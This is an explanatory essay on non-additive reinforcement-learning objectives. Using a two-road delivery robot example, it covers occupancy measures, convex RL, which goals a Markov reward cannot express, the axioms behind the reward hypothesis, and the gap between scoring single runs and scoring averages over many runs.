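# Non-additive objectives in sequential decisions: matching state distributions and covering many behaviours

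## Policies, returns and how often each state is visited

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a robot or a program, acts, observes the result, and acts again. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. This suits many tasks, because a designer can often say what each step is worth. An objective is additive if it equals the expected sum of fixed rewards of this kind.

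Other goals concern the overall pattern of behaviour, which makes it much harder to assign a reward to each step. For example, someone may want an agent to visit places about as often as a human expert does, or to keep using several good ways of doing a job. Such a goal is a non-additive objective if no sum of fixed rewards can express it.

A small example shows the difficulty. A delivery robot leaves its depot every morning by route A or route B, and its owner wants it to take route A on 70% of days, perhaps to share the wear between two roads. Suppose the owner gives the robot $a$ points for each day on A and $b$ points for each day on B. If $a$ is even slightly larger than $b$, the robot scores most by taking A every day. If $b$ is larger, it scores most by taking B every day. If the two are equal, every split of the days scores the same, so 70% is no better than any other. The problem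 seems to be that the 71st day on A in a hundred adds as many points as the first, although the owner wanted only 70.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) define its parts in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. A state $s$ describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do there. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and uses the same probabilities at every step. More general policies may depend on the whole history, but this doesn't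 help to maximise a sum of rewards, because some stationary policy is always among the best.

The depot problem has one state, "at the depot in the morning", and two actions, taking road A and taking road B. The robot is back by the next morning whichever road it takes, so both actions return it to the same state with probability 1. A stationary policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of taking A, and the owner wants $p = 0.7$.

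Two more ingredients turn behaviour into a score. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the payment for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later payments count for less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the return of one run as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ over all the runs that policy $\pi$ may produce. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and a payment of 1 for each day on A and 0 for each day on B, a robot that always takes A collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A robot with policy $p$ expects $10p$.

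### The occupancy measure

The return mixes up what the agent does with what each thing it does is worth. The occupancy measure keeps only the first: it is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. In formula,

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} w_t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a), \qquad \text{with weights } w_t = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t.$$

When $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and they add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that these weights form a geometric distribution over time steps. If someone halts the robot with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, then $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state $s$ and taking action $a$ when halted. Some authors, including Karwowski and colleagues, leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, so their entries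 add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1. The choice makes no substantive difference, but it is a common source of stray factors when comparing papers.

The depot robot chooses A with probability $p$ every day, so $d_\pi(\text{depot}, A) = p$ and $d_\pi(\text{depot}, B) = 1-p$ for any discount factor.

Expected return depends on the policy only through this measure. The derivation takes four lines:

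$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\, r(s,a) \\
&= \sum_{s,a} r(s,a) \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a) \\
&= \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line takes the expectation of each step's reward separately, which is valid because bounded rewards and discounting make the infinite sum converge. The third line swaps the two sums and moves $r(s,a)$ in front of the sum over time. This is possible only because the reward is fixed, so the same pair earns the same reward at every step, regardless of what else the agent has done. In the last line, the inner sum is replaced by the occupancy measure without its factor $1-\gamma$. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the same identity for long-run averages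 as well, where the occupancy measure is the undiscounted share of steps spent on each pair.

So expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, with the rewards as its coefficients. Up to the constant factor, the depot robot's expected return is $ap + b(1-p)$, or $b + (a-b)p$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, this gives 2 for always B, 3 for always A and 2.7 for the 70% policy the owner wants. The occupancy measure of the 70% policy is an average of those of "always A" and "always B", with weights 0.7 and 0.3. By linearity, its return is the same weighted average of their returns, so it can tie with the other two but cannot beat both. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for a similar reason, some goals cannot be achieved with any fixed reward.

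### Which occupancy measures are possible

An agent cannot spend its time just anywhere. To be in a state, it must have started there or arrived from somewhere else, and this bookkeeping settles which occupancy measures some policy can achieve. Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability that a run starts in state $s$. The measure $d$ must have no negative entries, and for every state $s$ it must satisfy

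$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a').$$

The left side is the total share of time in state $s$. The first term on the right is the share due to step 0, which has weight $1-\gamma$. The second term covers all later visits. Each follows some pair $(s',a')$ one step earlier, and its weight is $\gamma$ times the weight of that earlier step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the condition as conservation of flow, with the discounted rate of entering a state equal to the rate of leaving it, and traces the linear-programming treatment of such problems to Manne (1960) and d'Epenoux (1963). Summing the equations over all states gives $D = (1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, where $D$ is the sum of all the shares. Hence $D = 1$, and no separate constraint is needed to make the shares sum to one.

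When states and actions are finite, these conditions are a finite set of linear equations and inequalities, so the measures that satisfy them form a convex polytope. This is the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions, and the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Karwowski and colleagues show that with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions in each, the polytope lies in a flat space of dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$. For the depot that is $1 \times (2-1) = 1$, so the polytope is a line segment. Its ends are "always A", with shares $(1, 0)$, and "always B", with shares $(0, 1)$, and the owner's goal is the point $(0.7, 0.3)$ between them. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, and the goal is not at a corner.

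It is also possible to go back from a measure to a policy. The formula is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')},$$

the time spent on action $a$ in state $s$ as a fraction of all the time spent in $s$. In a state that the agent never visits, the denominator is zero and any choice will do; Zahavy and colleagues give every action the same probability there. For the depot the formula returns $0.7/(0.7+0.3) = 0.7$, which looks like a lot of machinery for very little.

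A slower route B shows why the recovery formula is needed. Suppose B takes two days, so the robot wakes up once in a second state, "on the road", and gets home that evening. To work with long-run shares, we set $\gamma = 1$ in the flow equations and require the shares to add up to 1. Every morning on the road follows a morning on which the robot chose B, so those two shares are equal. If A is to take 70% of days, the remaining 30% splits into 15% for choosing B at the depot and 15% for the road. The recovery formula then gives $0.7/(0.7+0.15) \approx 0.82$, so the robot must choose A on about 82% of its departures. If it chose A on only 70% of departures, it would spend about 54% of its days on A, because each choice of B takes two days.

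In general, the share of days on A in this version is $p/(2-p)$, which is nonlinear in $p$, but this share is also just one entry of the occupancy measure. Belomestny and colleagues use the term hidden convexity for problems that are non-convex in the policy but can be made convex by searching over occupancy measures and recovering the policy afterwards.

A policy with memory cannot reach measures outside the polytope. For long-run averages, Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that policies that use the whole history add no new occupancy measures, provided that states and actions are finite and that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single recurring set of states. In the original depot, with its one-day routes, a robot that repeats a fixed timetable of seven days of A followed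 by three of B has a long-run share of 0.7 for A, the same as a robot that chooses A each morning with probability $p = 0.7$. The timetable's discounted share is higher because the days on A come first: about 0.80 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.71 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that chooses at random with $p = 0.80$ matches the first of these figures. An owner who wants A on 70% of days should keep the discount factor close to 1 or work with long-run averages.

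According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), any average of several policies' discounted occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of a single stationary randomised policy. Suppose a robot chooses its route at random on the first morning, with a 70% chance of A, and keeps to it for ever. This is a mixture policy. Averaged over many runs, its occupancy measure is again $(0.7, 0.3)$, although no single run contains both routes. Whether the robot does what the owner wants depends on whether the goal applies to each run or to the average over runs.

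### Entropy, KL divergence and convexity

Goals about patterns of behaviour need a way to say how spread out a set of shares is and how far it lies from another set. The usual measure of spread is entropy. For a probability distribution $P$ over finitely many outcomes it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x) \ln P(x),$$

with $0 \ln 0$ counted as 0. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses dice to illustrate it. A fair die has entropy $\ln 6$, about 1.79, and loading the die lowers the figure, because the result becomes easier to guess. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For the owner's 70:30 split it is $-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61$, somewhat below the maximum for two outcomes, $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

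The entropy depends on which shares go into the formula. State entropy measures how evenly an agent's visits are spread over states, and action entropy measures how random its choice is within each state. The 0.61 in the one-state depot is action entropy. State entropy there is zero for every policy because the robot is at the depot every morning.

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

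$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree exactly and positive otherwise. For a robot that tosses a fair coin and a 70:30 target, the divergence with the robot's shares as $P$ is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.3) = -0.168 + 0.255$, which is 0.087. With the target as $P$ it is 0.082. These two values are close, but in other cases the difference can be enormous. By the convention in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the divergence is infinite whenever $P$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $Q$. For a robot that always takes A, the divergence is 0.36 with the robot's shares as $P$ and infinite with the target as $P$.

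The divergence is convex and entropy is concave, which makes both manageable. A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex functions*, call a function concave if its negative is convex, so a concave function looks like a dome. A straight line is both convex and concave. For the depot robot, the divergence of its shares from the target is 1.20 at $p = 0$ and 0.36 at $p = 1$. At $p = 0.5$, the straight line between those values is at 0.78, above the true value of 0.087, as convexity requires. Entropy is zero at both ends and 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, so its graph lies above the straight line joining its ends.

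Belomestny and colleagues note that the same shapes appear in larger problems, where action entropy is concave in the occupancy measure and the KL divergence from an expert's measure is convex. Any local minimum of a convex function on a convex set is also a global minimum. Unlike a linear function, a curved convex function can have its only minimum in the interior of the set. For the depot robot, the divergence from the target is zero only at $p = 0.7$.

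## Testing whether a goal can be written as a reward

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, which gives a test for any goal that assigns a score $F(d)$ to each occupancy measure $d$. Take two achievable measures $d_1$ and $d_2$ and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the goal is additive, then

$$F(\alpha d_1 + (1-\alpha)\, d_2) = \alpha F(d_1) + (1-\alpha) F(d_2).$$

Conversely, a function that passes for every pair is linear up to a constant. Because the shares sum to 1, a designer can absorb the constant by adding it to every reward. If even one pair fails, no sum of fixed rewards equals $F$.

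Sometimes only the ranking of policies matters, not their exact scores. A failed equation is then not conclusive. In the depot, for example, the score $-(1-p)^2$ is not linear, but it ranks policies exactly as a reward of 1 for each day on A does. Rankings need a different test. Under a fixed reward, the return of an average of two measures lies between their returns, so the average can never rank above both or below both. Suppose the 70% goal is scored by squared distance from the target shares, with smaller distances better. The policies $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.8$ are both at squared distance $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and their average, $p = 0.7$, is at zero. The average ranks above both, so no fixed reward can produce this ranking.

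### What a fixed reward can single out

Rewarding each route still can't make $p = 0.7$ the only best policy, even if the owner doesn't care how the reward ranks bad policies. As before, if the rewards for the two routes differ, the only best policy is either $p = 1$ or $p = 0$. If they are equal, every $p$ is optimal, including 0.7. A robot that takes A on 20% of days then gets the same reward as one that takes it on 70%, so nothing corrects a drift from 70% to 20%.

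Zahavy and colleagues give the general argument in their Lemma 1, which shows that there is an MDP and a convex function $f$ for which no fixed reward has the same set of best occupancy measures as $f$. Any fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, but for some choices of $f$ no deterministic policy is optimal. Their example is negative entropy, which in the depot has its only minimum at $p = 0.5$. They optimize such objectives with rewards that change during training.

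*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) lists several goals that are functions of the state distribution, and Zahavy and colleagues give a similar list. The table applies the test to five of them. In the table, $d(s)$ is the total share of time in state $s$, $d_E$ is the expert's measure, and $d_z$ is the measure of skill $z$, which the agent uses with probability $p(z)$.

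| Goal | Formula | Can a fixed reward express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Return | maximise $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ | Yes |
| Return under a linear constraint | maximise $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ subject to $\sum c(s,a)\,d(s,a) \le k$ | Not in general |
| Matching an expert | minimise $\lVert d - d_E \rVert^2$ or $\mathrm{KL}(d \,\Vert\, d_E)$ | Not in general; the best policy alone, if the expert is deterministic |
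| State entropy | maximise $-\sum_s d(s) \ln d(s)$ | Not in general |
| Distinct skills | maximise $\sum_z p(z)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(d_z \,\Vert\, \sum_k p(k)\, d_k\big)$ | No, because the right reward for one skill depends on the others |

In the constrained case, the objective and the constraint are both linear, but the constraint cuts off part of the polytope and can create a new corner where the best policy has to randomise. Suppose a day on A gives a reward of 3, a day on B gives 2, and the owner caps A at 70% of days. The best policy is then $p = 0.7$. No fixed penalty for using A would make this the only best policy, because a penalty below 1 leaves A the better road every day, a penalty above 1 makes B better, and a penalty of exactly 1 makes the two roads tie.

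In expert matching, if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for copying that action and 0 for anything else makes the expert's occupancy measure the only optimal one. This reward may still rank imperfect imitators differently than the distance in the table does.

In the last row, unlike the others, the agent maximises a convex function. Zahavy and colleagues point out that this takes it outside convex reinforcement learning. Suppose the depot robot has two equally likely skills and the formula compares how often each takes routes A and B. If one skill always takes A and the other always takes B, the score is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Swapping the skills gives the same score. Averaging the two arrangements makes both skills take A half the time, which scores zero, lower than either arrangement.

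### Sets and orderings of behaviours

A designer may have no formula, just a view about which behaviour is acceptable. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study three ways to state such a view. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, which must all earn the same return while every other policy earns less; a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open; or a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The reward must be Markov, so it may depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They prove that for each kind of task there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

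One small counterexample covers all three. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day, in the morning and in the evening, and the owner wants it to use a different road each time. There are two states and four deterministic policies: AA, AB, BA and BB. The acceptable ones are AB and BA. Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for what each road adds to the return in the morning, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ for what it adds in the evening, with any discounting included. Then

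$$(m_A + e_B) + (m_B + e_A) = (m_A + e_A) + (m_B + e_B).$$

The acceptable policies, AB and BA, together earn exactly as much reward as AA and BB, so they cannot both earn more than AA and BB. If AB and BA tie for best, all four policies tie. The value of a road in the evening depends on the road taken that morning, but a Markov reward scores each trip separately. Adding the morning's road to the evening state would solve this problem. Abel and colleagues use the same exclusive-or pattern in their proof. They also give a more natural case, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose any of the four.

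They also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have equal return, and require each fringe policy to fall short of them by at least $\varepsilon$.
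4. Find the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, those rewards express the task. If not, no reward does.

Every requirement is linear in the unknown rewards, so step 4 is a linear programme, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Checking only the fringe is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering the return. Any such path from a bad policy to an acceptable one must pass through the fringe, and the programme already requires fringe policies to have lower returns than acceptable ones. For the two-trip robot, both AA and BB are on the fringe. Adding their inequalities and using the equation above gives $0 \ge 2\varepsilon$, so the procedure correctly reports failure.

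The procedure relies on the assumption that rewards can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem restricted to finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

They ran the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They note that this trend may be specific to these tiny environments, but it is a bad sign for anyone who wants a reward to keep several very different behaviours equally attractive. A looser standard helps in some cases. If the owner of the two-trip robot rejects only BB, no reward makes the other three policies exactly equal and BB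 worse, but a higher reward for A than for B on both trips puts all three above BB.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so their three kinds of task exclude a robot that tosses a weighted coin every morning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, include randomised policies and require the reward to reproduce a ranking of all policies. This is a strong requirement, since they note that some reward can always make a given deterministic policy optimal. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. That seems right for most practical uses, but it means that some of their impossibility results concern rankings whose top policy a reward could still pick out.

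Their first result concerns agents with several rewards, and so several expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$. A rule for trading these off is equivalent to a single Markov reward only if it ranks policies by a weighted sum $w_1 J_1 + \dots + w_k J_k$. This excludes maximising the lowest return, counting how many returns reach a threshold, and giving one return strict priority over another. The 70% goal can be written as the first of these. Suppose one reward gives $1/0.7$ for each day on A and the other gives $1/0.3$ for each day on B. The two normalised returns are then $p/0.7$ and $(1-p)/0.3$. At $p = 0.7$ both equal 1, and at any other $p$ one of them is below 1, so a robot that maximises the lower of the two takes A on exactly 70% of days, which no single fixed reward can ensure.

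Attitudes to risk are also hard to express as rewards. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate ask whether a second reward could build this function in. For discount factors of at least 0.5, they prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. The standard risk-averse functions do more than rescale and shift, so a second reward cannot reproduce them. A cautious agent's next choice may depend on how much reward it has already collected, while a Markov reward does not depend on the past. The proof covers every conceivable trajectory, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment,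 where no run returns to an earlier state, they show that a designer can build in any function of the return, but only by knowing the environment in detail.

Their third class is modal tasks, in the philosophical sense of "modal": tasks about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this task, because the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. This is a serious limitation for a robot that will work in places its designer has never mapped.

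### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, an older claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of one numerical reward.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) defend a different claim in *Reward is enough* and warn against confusing the two. They propose that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, yet developed openings and tactics that earlier researchers had tried to capture with separate objectives. Their claim could be true even if some goals cannot be written as a reward, because it requires only that many rewards lead to intelligent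 behaviour.

*Reward is enough* also says that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. The first example agrees with Skalse and Abate, and the second seems to contradict them. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions. In *Reward is enough*, the environment issues the reward and may take the whole history into account, which a Markov reward cannot do.

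Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents need a list of rewards, one for each objective. They argue that weighted sums miss some good compromises and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. The first point is weaker when policies may randomise, because mixing fills the gaps between the available compromises. Each efficient compromise is then optimal under some weighting, though it may only tie with others, as in the depot. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of length one.

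Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly what a goal must be like for Sutton's claim to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
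- Transitivity: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ and $Y$ is at least as good as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$.
- Independence: $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ exactly when $qX + (1-q)Z$ is at least as good as $qY + (1-q)Z$, for any $Z$ and any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $Y$ ranks between $X$ and $Z$, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.

A preference that meets all four axioms has a utility $u$, and the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes independence as a cancellation law because it lets us strike out whatever two lotteries have in common. If a preference breaks any of the four axioms, it has no such utility. For example, someone who prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A breaks transitivity. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026)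 points out that no reward fits this cycle, because the differences in reward around a loop must add up to zero.

These four conditions already give a reward of a kind. If $u$ is the utility of a history, the designer can pay the agent for each step the amount by which that step raises $u$. But this payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had shown that a plain sum of rewards requires more, and Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. With it, the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ takes the form

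$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where the discount $\gamma(t)$ may vary from step to step. They prove that a preference has a Markov reward in this sense if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

The two-trip robot violates the fifth condition. The owner prefers B in the evening after a morning on A, and A in the evening after a morning on B. The formula would therefore have to make an evening on B worth both more and less than an evening on A, which is impossible.

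### Preferring a lottery to either route

The depot goal can violate independence instead. Suppose the robot makes a single trip, and the owner strictly prefers a lottery $L$, with a 70% chance of route A and a 30% chance of route B, to either route for certain. Completeness implies that at least one route is at least as good as the other.

If A is at least as good as B, independence with $q = 0.3$ and $Z = A$ implies that $0.3A + 0.7A$, which is just A, is at least as good as $0.3B + 0.7A$, which is $L$. If B is at least as good as A, independence with $q = 0.7$ and $Z = B$ implies that B is at least as good as $0.7A + 0.3B$, which is again $L$. In either case, one of the certain routes is at least as good as the lottery, which contradicts the owner's preference. A history-dependent reward cannot help, because it also gives a lottery the average of its outcomes' utilities.

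The capped version of the goal breaks the same axiom. If A pays 3 and B pays 2, and the chance of A may not exceed 70%, the owner ranks B above A, because choosing A with certainty breaks the cap. Mixing B half and half with B still gives B, which pays 2. Mixing A half and half with B stays under the cap and pays 2.5 on average, so the owner now prefers the option that includes A. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal in a two-step environment and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their account of goals. They do not try to declare the hypothesis simply true or false.

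Their case for independence is that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a chance of the apple to the same chance of the banana, if the alternative is chocolate in both cases. Applied to the depot, the argument is that the robot will end up on one road whatever the owner does, so a lottery does harm if it picks the worse road and gains nothing if the roads are equally good. An owner who replies that the aim is to share the wear between two roads is describing a preference about many trips, in which a history with 70 days on A and 30 on B is a better outcome than one with 100 days on A. This preference can satisfy independence but breaks the fifth axiom, so a reward that depends on the history can express it.

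But this reply doesn't cover every reason for randomising. An owner who varies the route so that thieves can't predict it cares about the probabilities themselves, even for a single trip. A defender of the axioms could count the theft as part of the outcome, but the thieves respond to the robot's policy as well as the road it takes, so the environment no longer has the fixed transition probabilities of an MDP.

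Critics also question the other axioms. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that exclude incomparable or incommensurable values. The completeness axiom, for example, requires justice and mercy to be ranked against each other, even if they are ranked as equal. A related objection is that psychologists have found people violating the axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. This distinction means that human error does not count against the theorem, but it does not show that an owner who wants unpredictability has made an error.

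The critics largely accept the mathematics and mostly dispute the scope of the hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled by the five axioms, then argues that open-ended evolution involves a kind of goal-directedness that the hypothesis was never meant to cover. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that whether the hypothesis holds depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". If they include a preference for the lottery itself, the hypothesis is false, and the single-trip robot is a counterexample.

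## Deciding whether the goal concerns each run or the average of many

A depot robot could choose between two roads at random on its first morning, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and then always take the chosen road. It would meet the owner's 70:30 target on average, but never in a single run. This would work for an owner with a thousand such robots on the same two roads, since together they would split roughly as intended, but not for an owner with only one. So when the goal is a formula such as "squared distance from 70:30", the owner must also specify whether the shares come from one run or from the average of many.

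### Two objectives from one function

Write $\hat d$ for the shares of time that the agent actually spends on each state or action in one run. These shares vary from run to run, and their average $\mathbb{E}[\hat d]$ is the occupancy measure. A scoring function $F$ then gives two objectives:

$$\text{infinite trials: } F(\mathbb{E}[\hat d]), \qquad \text{finite trials: } \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)].$$

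The infinite-trials objective averages the shares over infinitely many runs and then applies $F$, whereas the finite-trials objective applies $F$ to each run and then averages the scores. If the owner pools $n$ runs before scoring them, $\hat d$ stands for the pooled shares.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and colleagues observed that most work on non-additive goals optimises the infinite-trials objective, although people usually deploy a policy for only a few runs. A trading strategy, for instance, runs in the market only once. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still define their goals on the distribution that a policy produces on average.

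For a linear $F$ the two objectives agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore never has to choose between them. For other functions, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference:

$$F \text{ concave: } F(\mathbb{E}[\hat d]) \ge \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)], \qquad F \text{ convex: } F(\mathbb{E}[\hat d]) \le \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)].$$

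This extends the straight-line test for convexity from two points to any number. Whether the designer maximises a concave function or minimises a convex one, the infinite-trials objective gives the more flattering score. (Readers who compare papers should know that *Challenging Common Assumptions* prints the convex direction beside a maximisation problem. The longer journal version, by Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, gives the concave one.)

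### Ten days at the depot

Let a run last ten days, count every day equally, and score it by squared distance from the target shares, so that lower is better. A run with a share $x$ of days on A scores $(x-0.7)^2 + (1-x-0.3)^2 = 2(x-0.7)^2$. Three robots all average 70% on A:

| Robot | Days on A in a run | Infinite-trials score | Finite-trials score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts its days and stops using A after seven | Always 7 | 0 | 0 |
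| Tosses a 70:30 coin every morning | 7 in 26.7% of runs | 0 | 0.042 |
| Tosses a 70:30 coin once and keeps the result | 10 or 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

The 26.7% is the binomial probability $\binom{10}{7}(0.7)^7(0.3)^3$. The infinite-trials objective gives all three robots the same score. On the finite-trials objective, the robot that keeps its first toss does ten times worse than the one that tosses daily.

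The entropy of the average shares can also differ from the entropy of each run. If the coin is fair and the robot keeps the first result, the average shares are 50:50 and their entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the maximum, but every run has entropy zero. If the robot tosses the fair coin again each morning, the entropy per run is 0.64 on average, and if it strictly alternates, the entropy is 0.69 in every run. Anyone who trains a mixture policy to raise entropy should check whether it raises the entropy of each run or only that of the average shares.

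*Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* lists which common goals are the same under both objectives, but two of its entries need care. It counts reward maximisation under a linear constraint as the same, which is right only if the constraint applies to the average. A robot that keeps its first toss meets a 70% cap on A on average but breaks the cap in 70% of its runs. Mutti and colleagues also state that, for matching an expert, the best achievable finite-trials score is always strictly worse than the best infinite-trials score. The counting robot is a counterexample because it scores zero on both. Jensen's inequality is strict for a curved function only if the shares vary between runs, and a policy with memory can sometimes remove that variation.

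### How large the gap can be

How much does a designer lose by optimising the average when single runs matter? Mutti and colleagues give an upper bound. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy for $n$ runs and $\pi^\star$ the best for infinitely many, and score both on $n$ runs. With confidence $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

which is of order $LT\sqrt{S/n}$. Here $T$ is the length of a run, $S$ is the number of states, and $L$ limits how steeply $F$ can change as the shares change. The proof first shows that the loss cannot exceed the gap between the two objectives for $\pi^\dagger$ plus the same gap for $\pi^\star$. The limit $L$ turns each gap into a distance between actual and expected shares, and a standard inequality for random samples bounds that distance.

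The bound is very loose for short runs. If we treat the two roads as states, the depot has $T = 10$, $S = 2$ and $L = 1.4$. For one run and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 290, although the squared distance cannot exceed 0.98. The actual loss from tossing a coin each day is 0.042 for one run and $0.042/n$ for $n$ pooled runs, so it also shrinks faster than the bound.

An upper bound cannot show that the gap is ever serious. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, supply a lower bound for a fixed policy. If $F$ is convex and curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$, then over $K$ runs

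$$\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)] - F(\mathbb{E}[\hat d]) \ \ge\ \frac{c}{2K} \sum_{s,a} \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d(s,a)\big],$$

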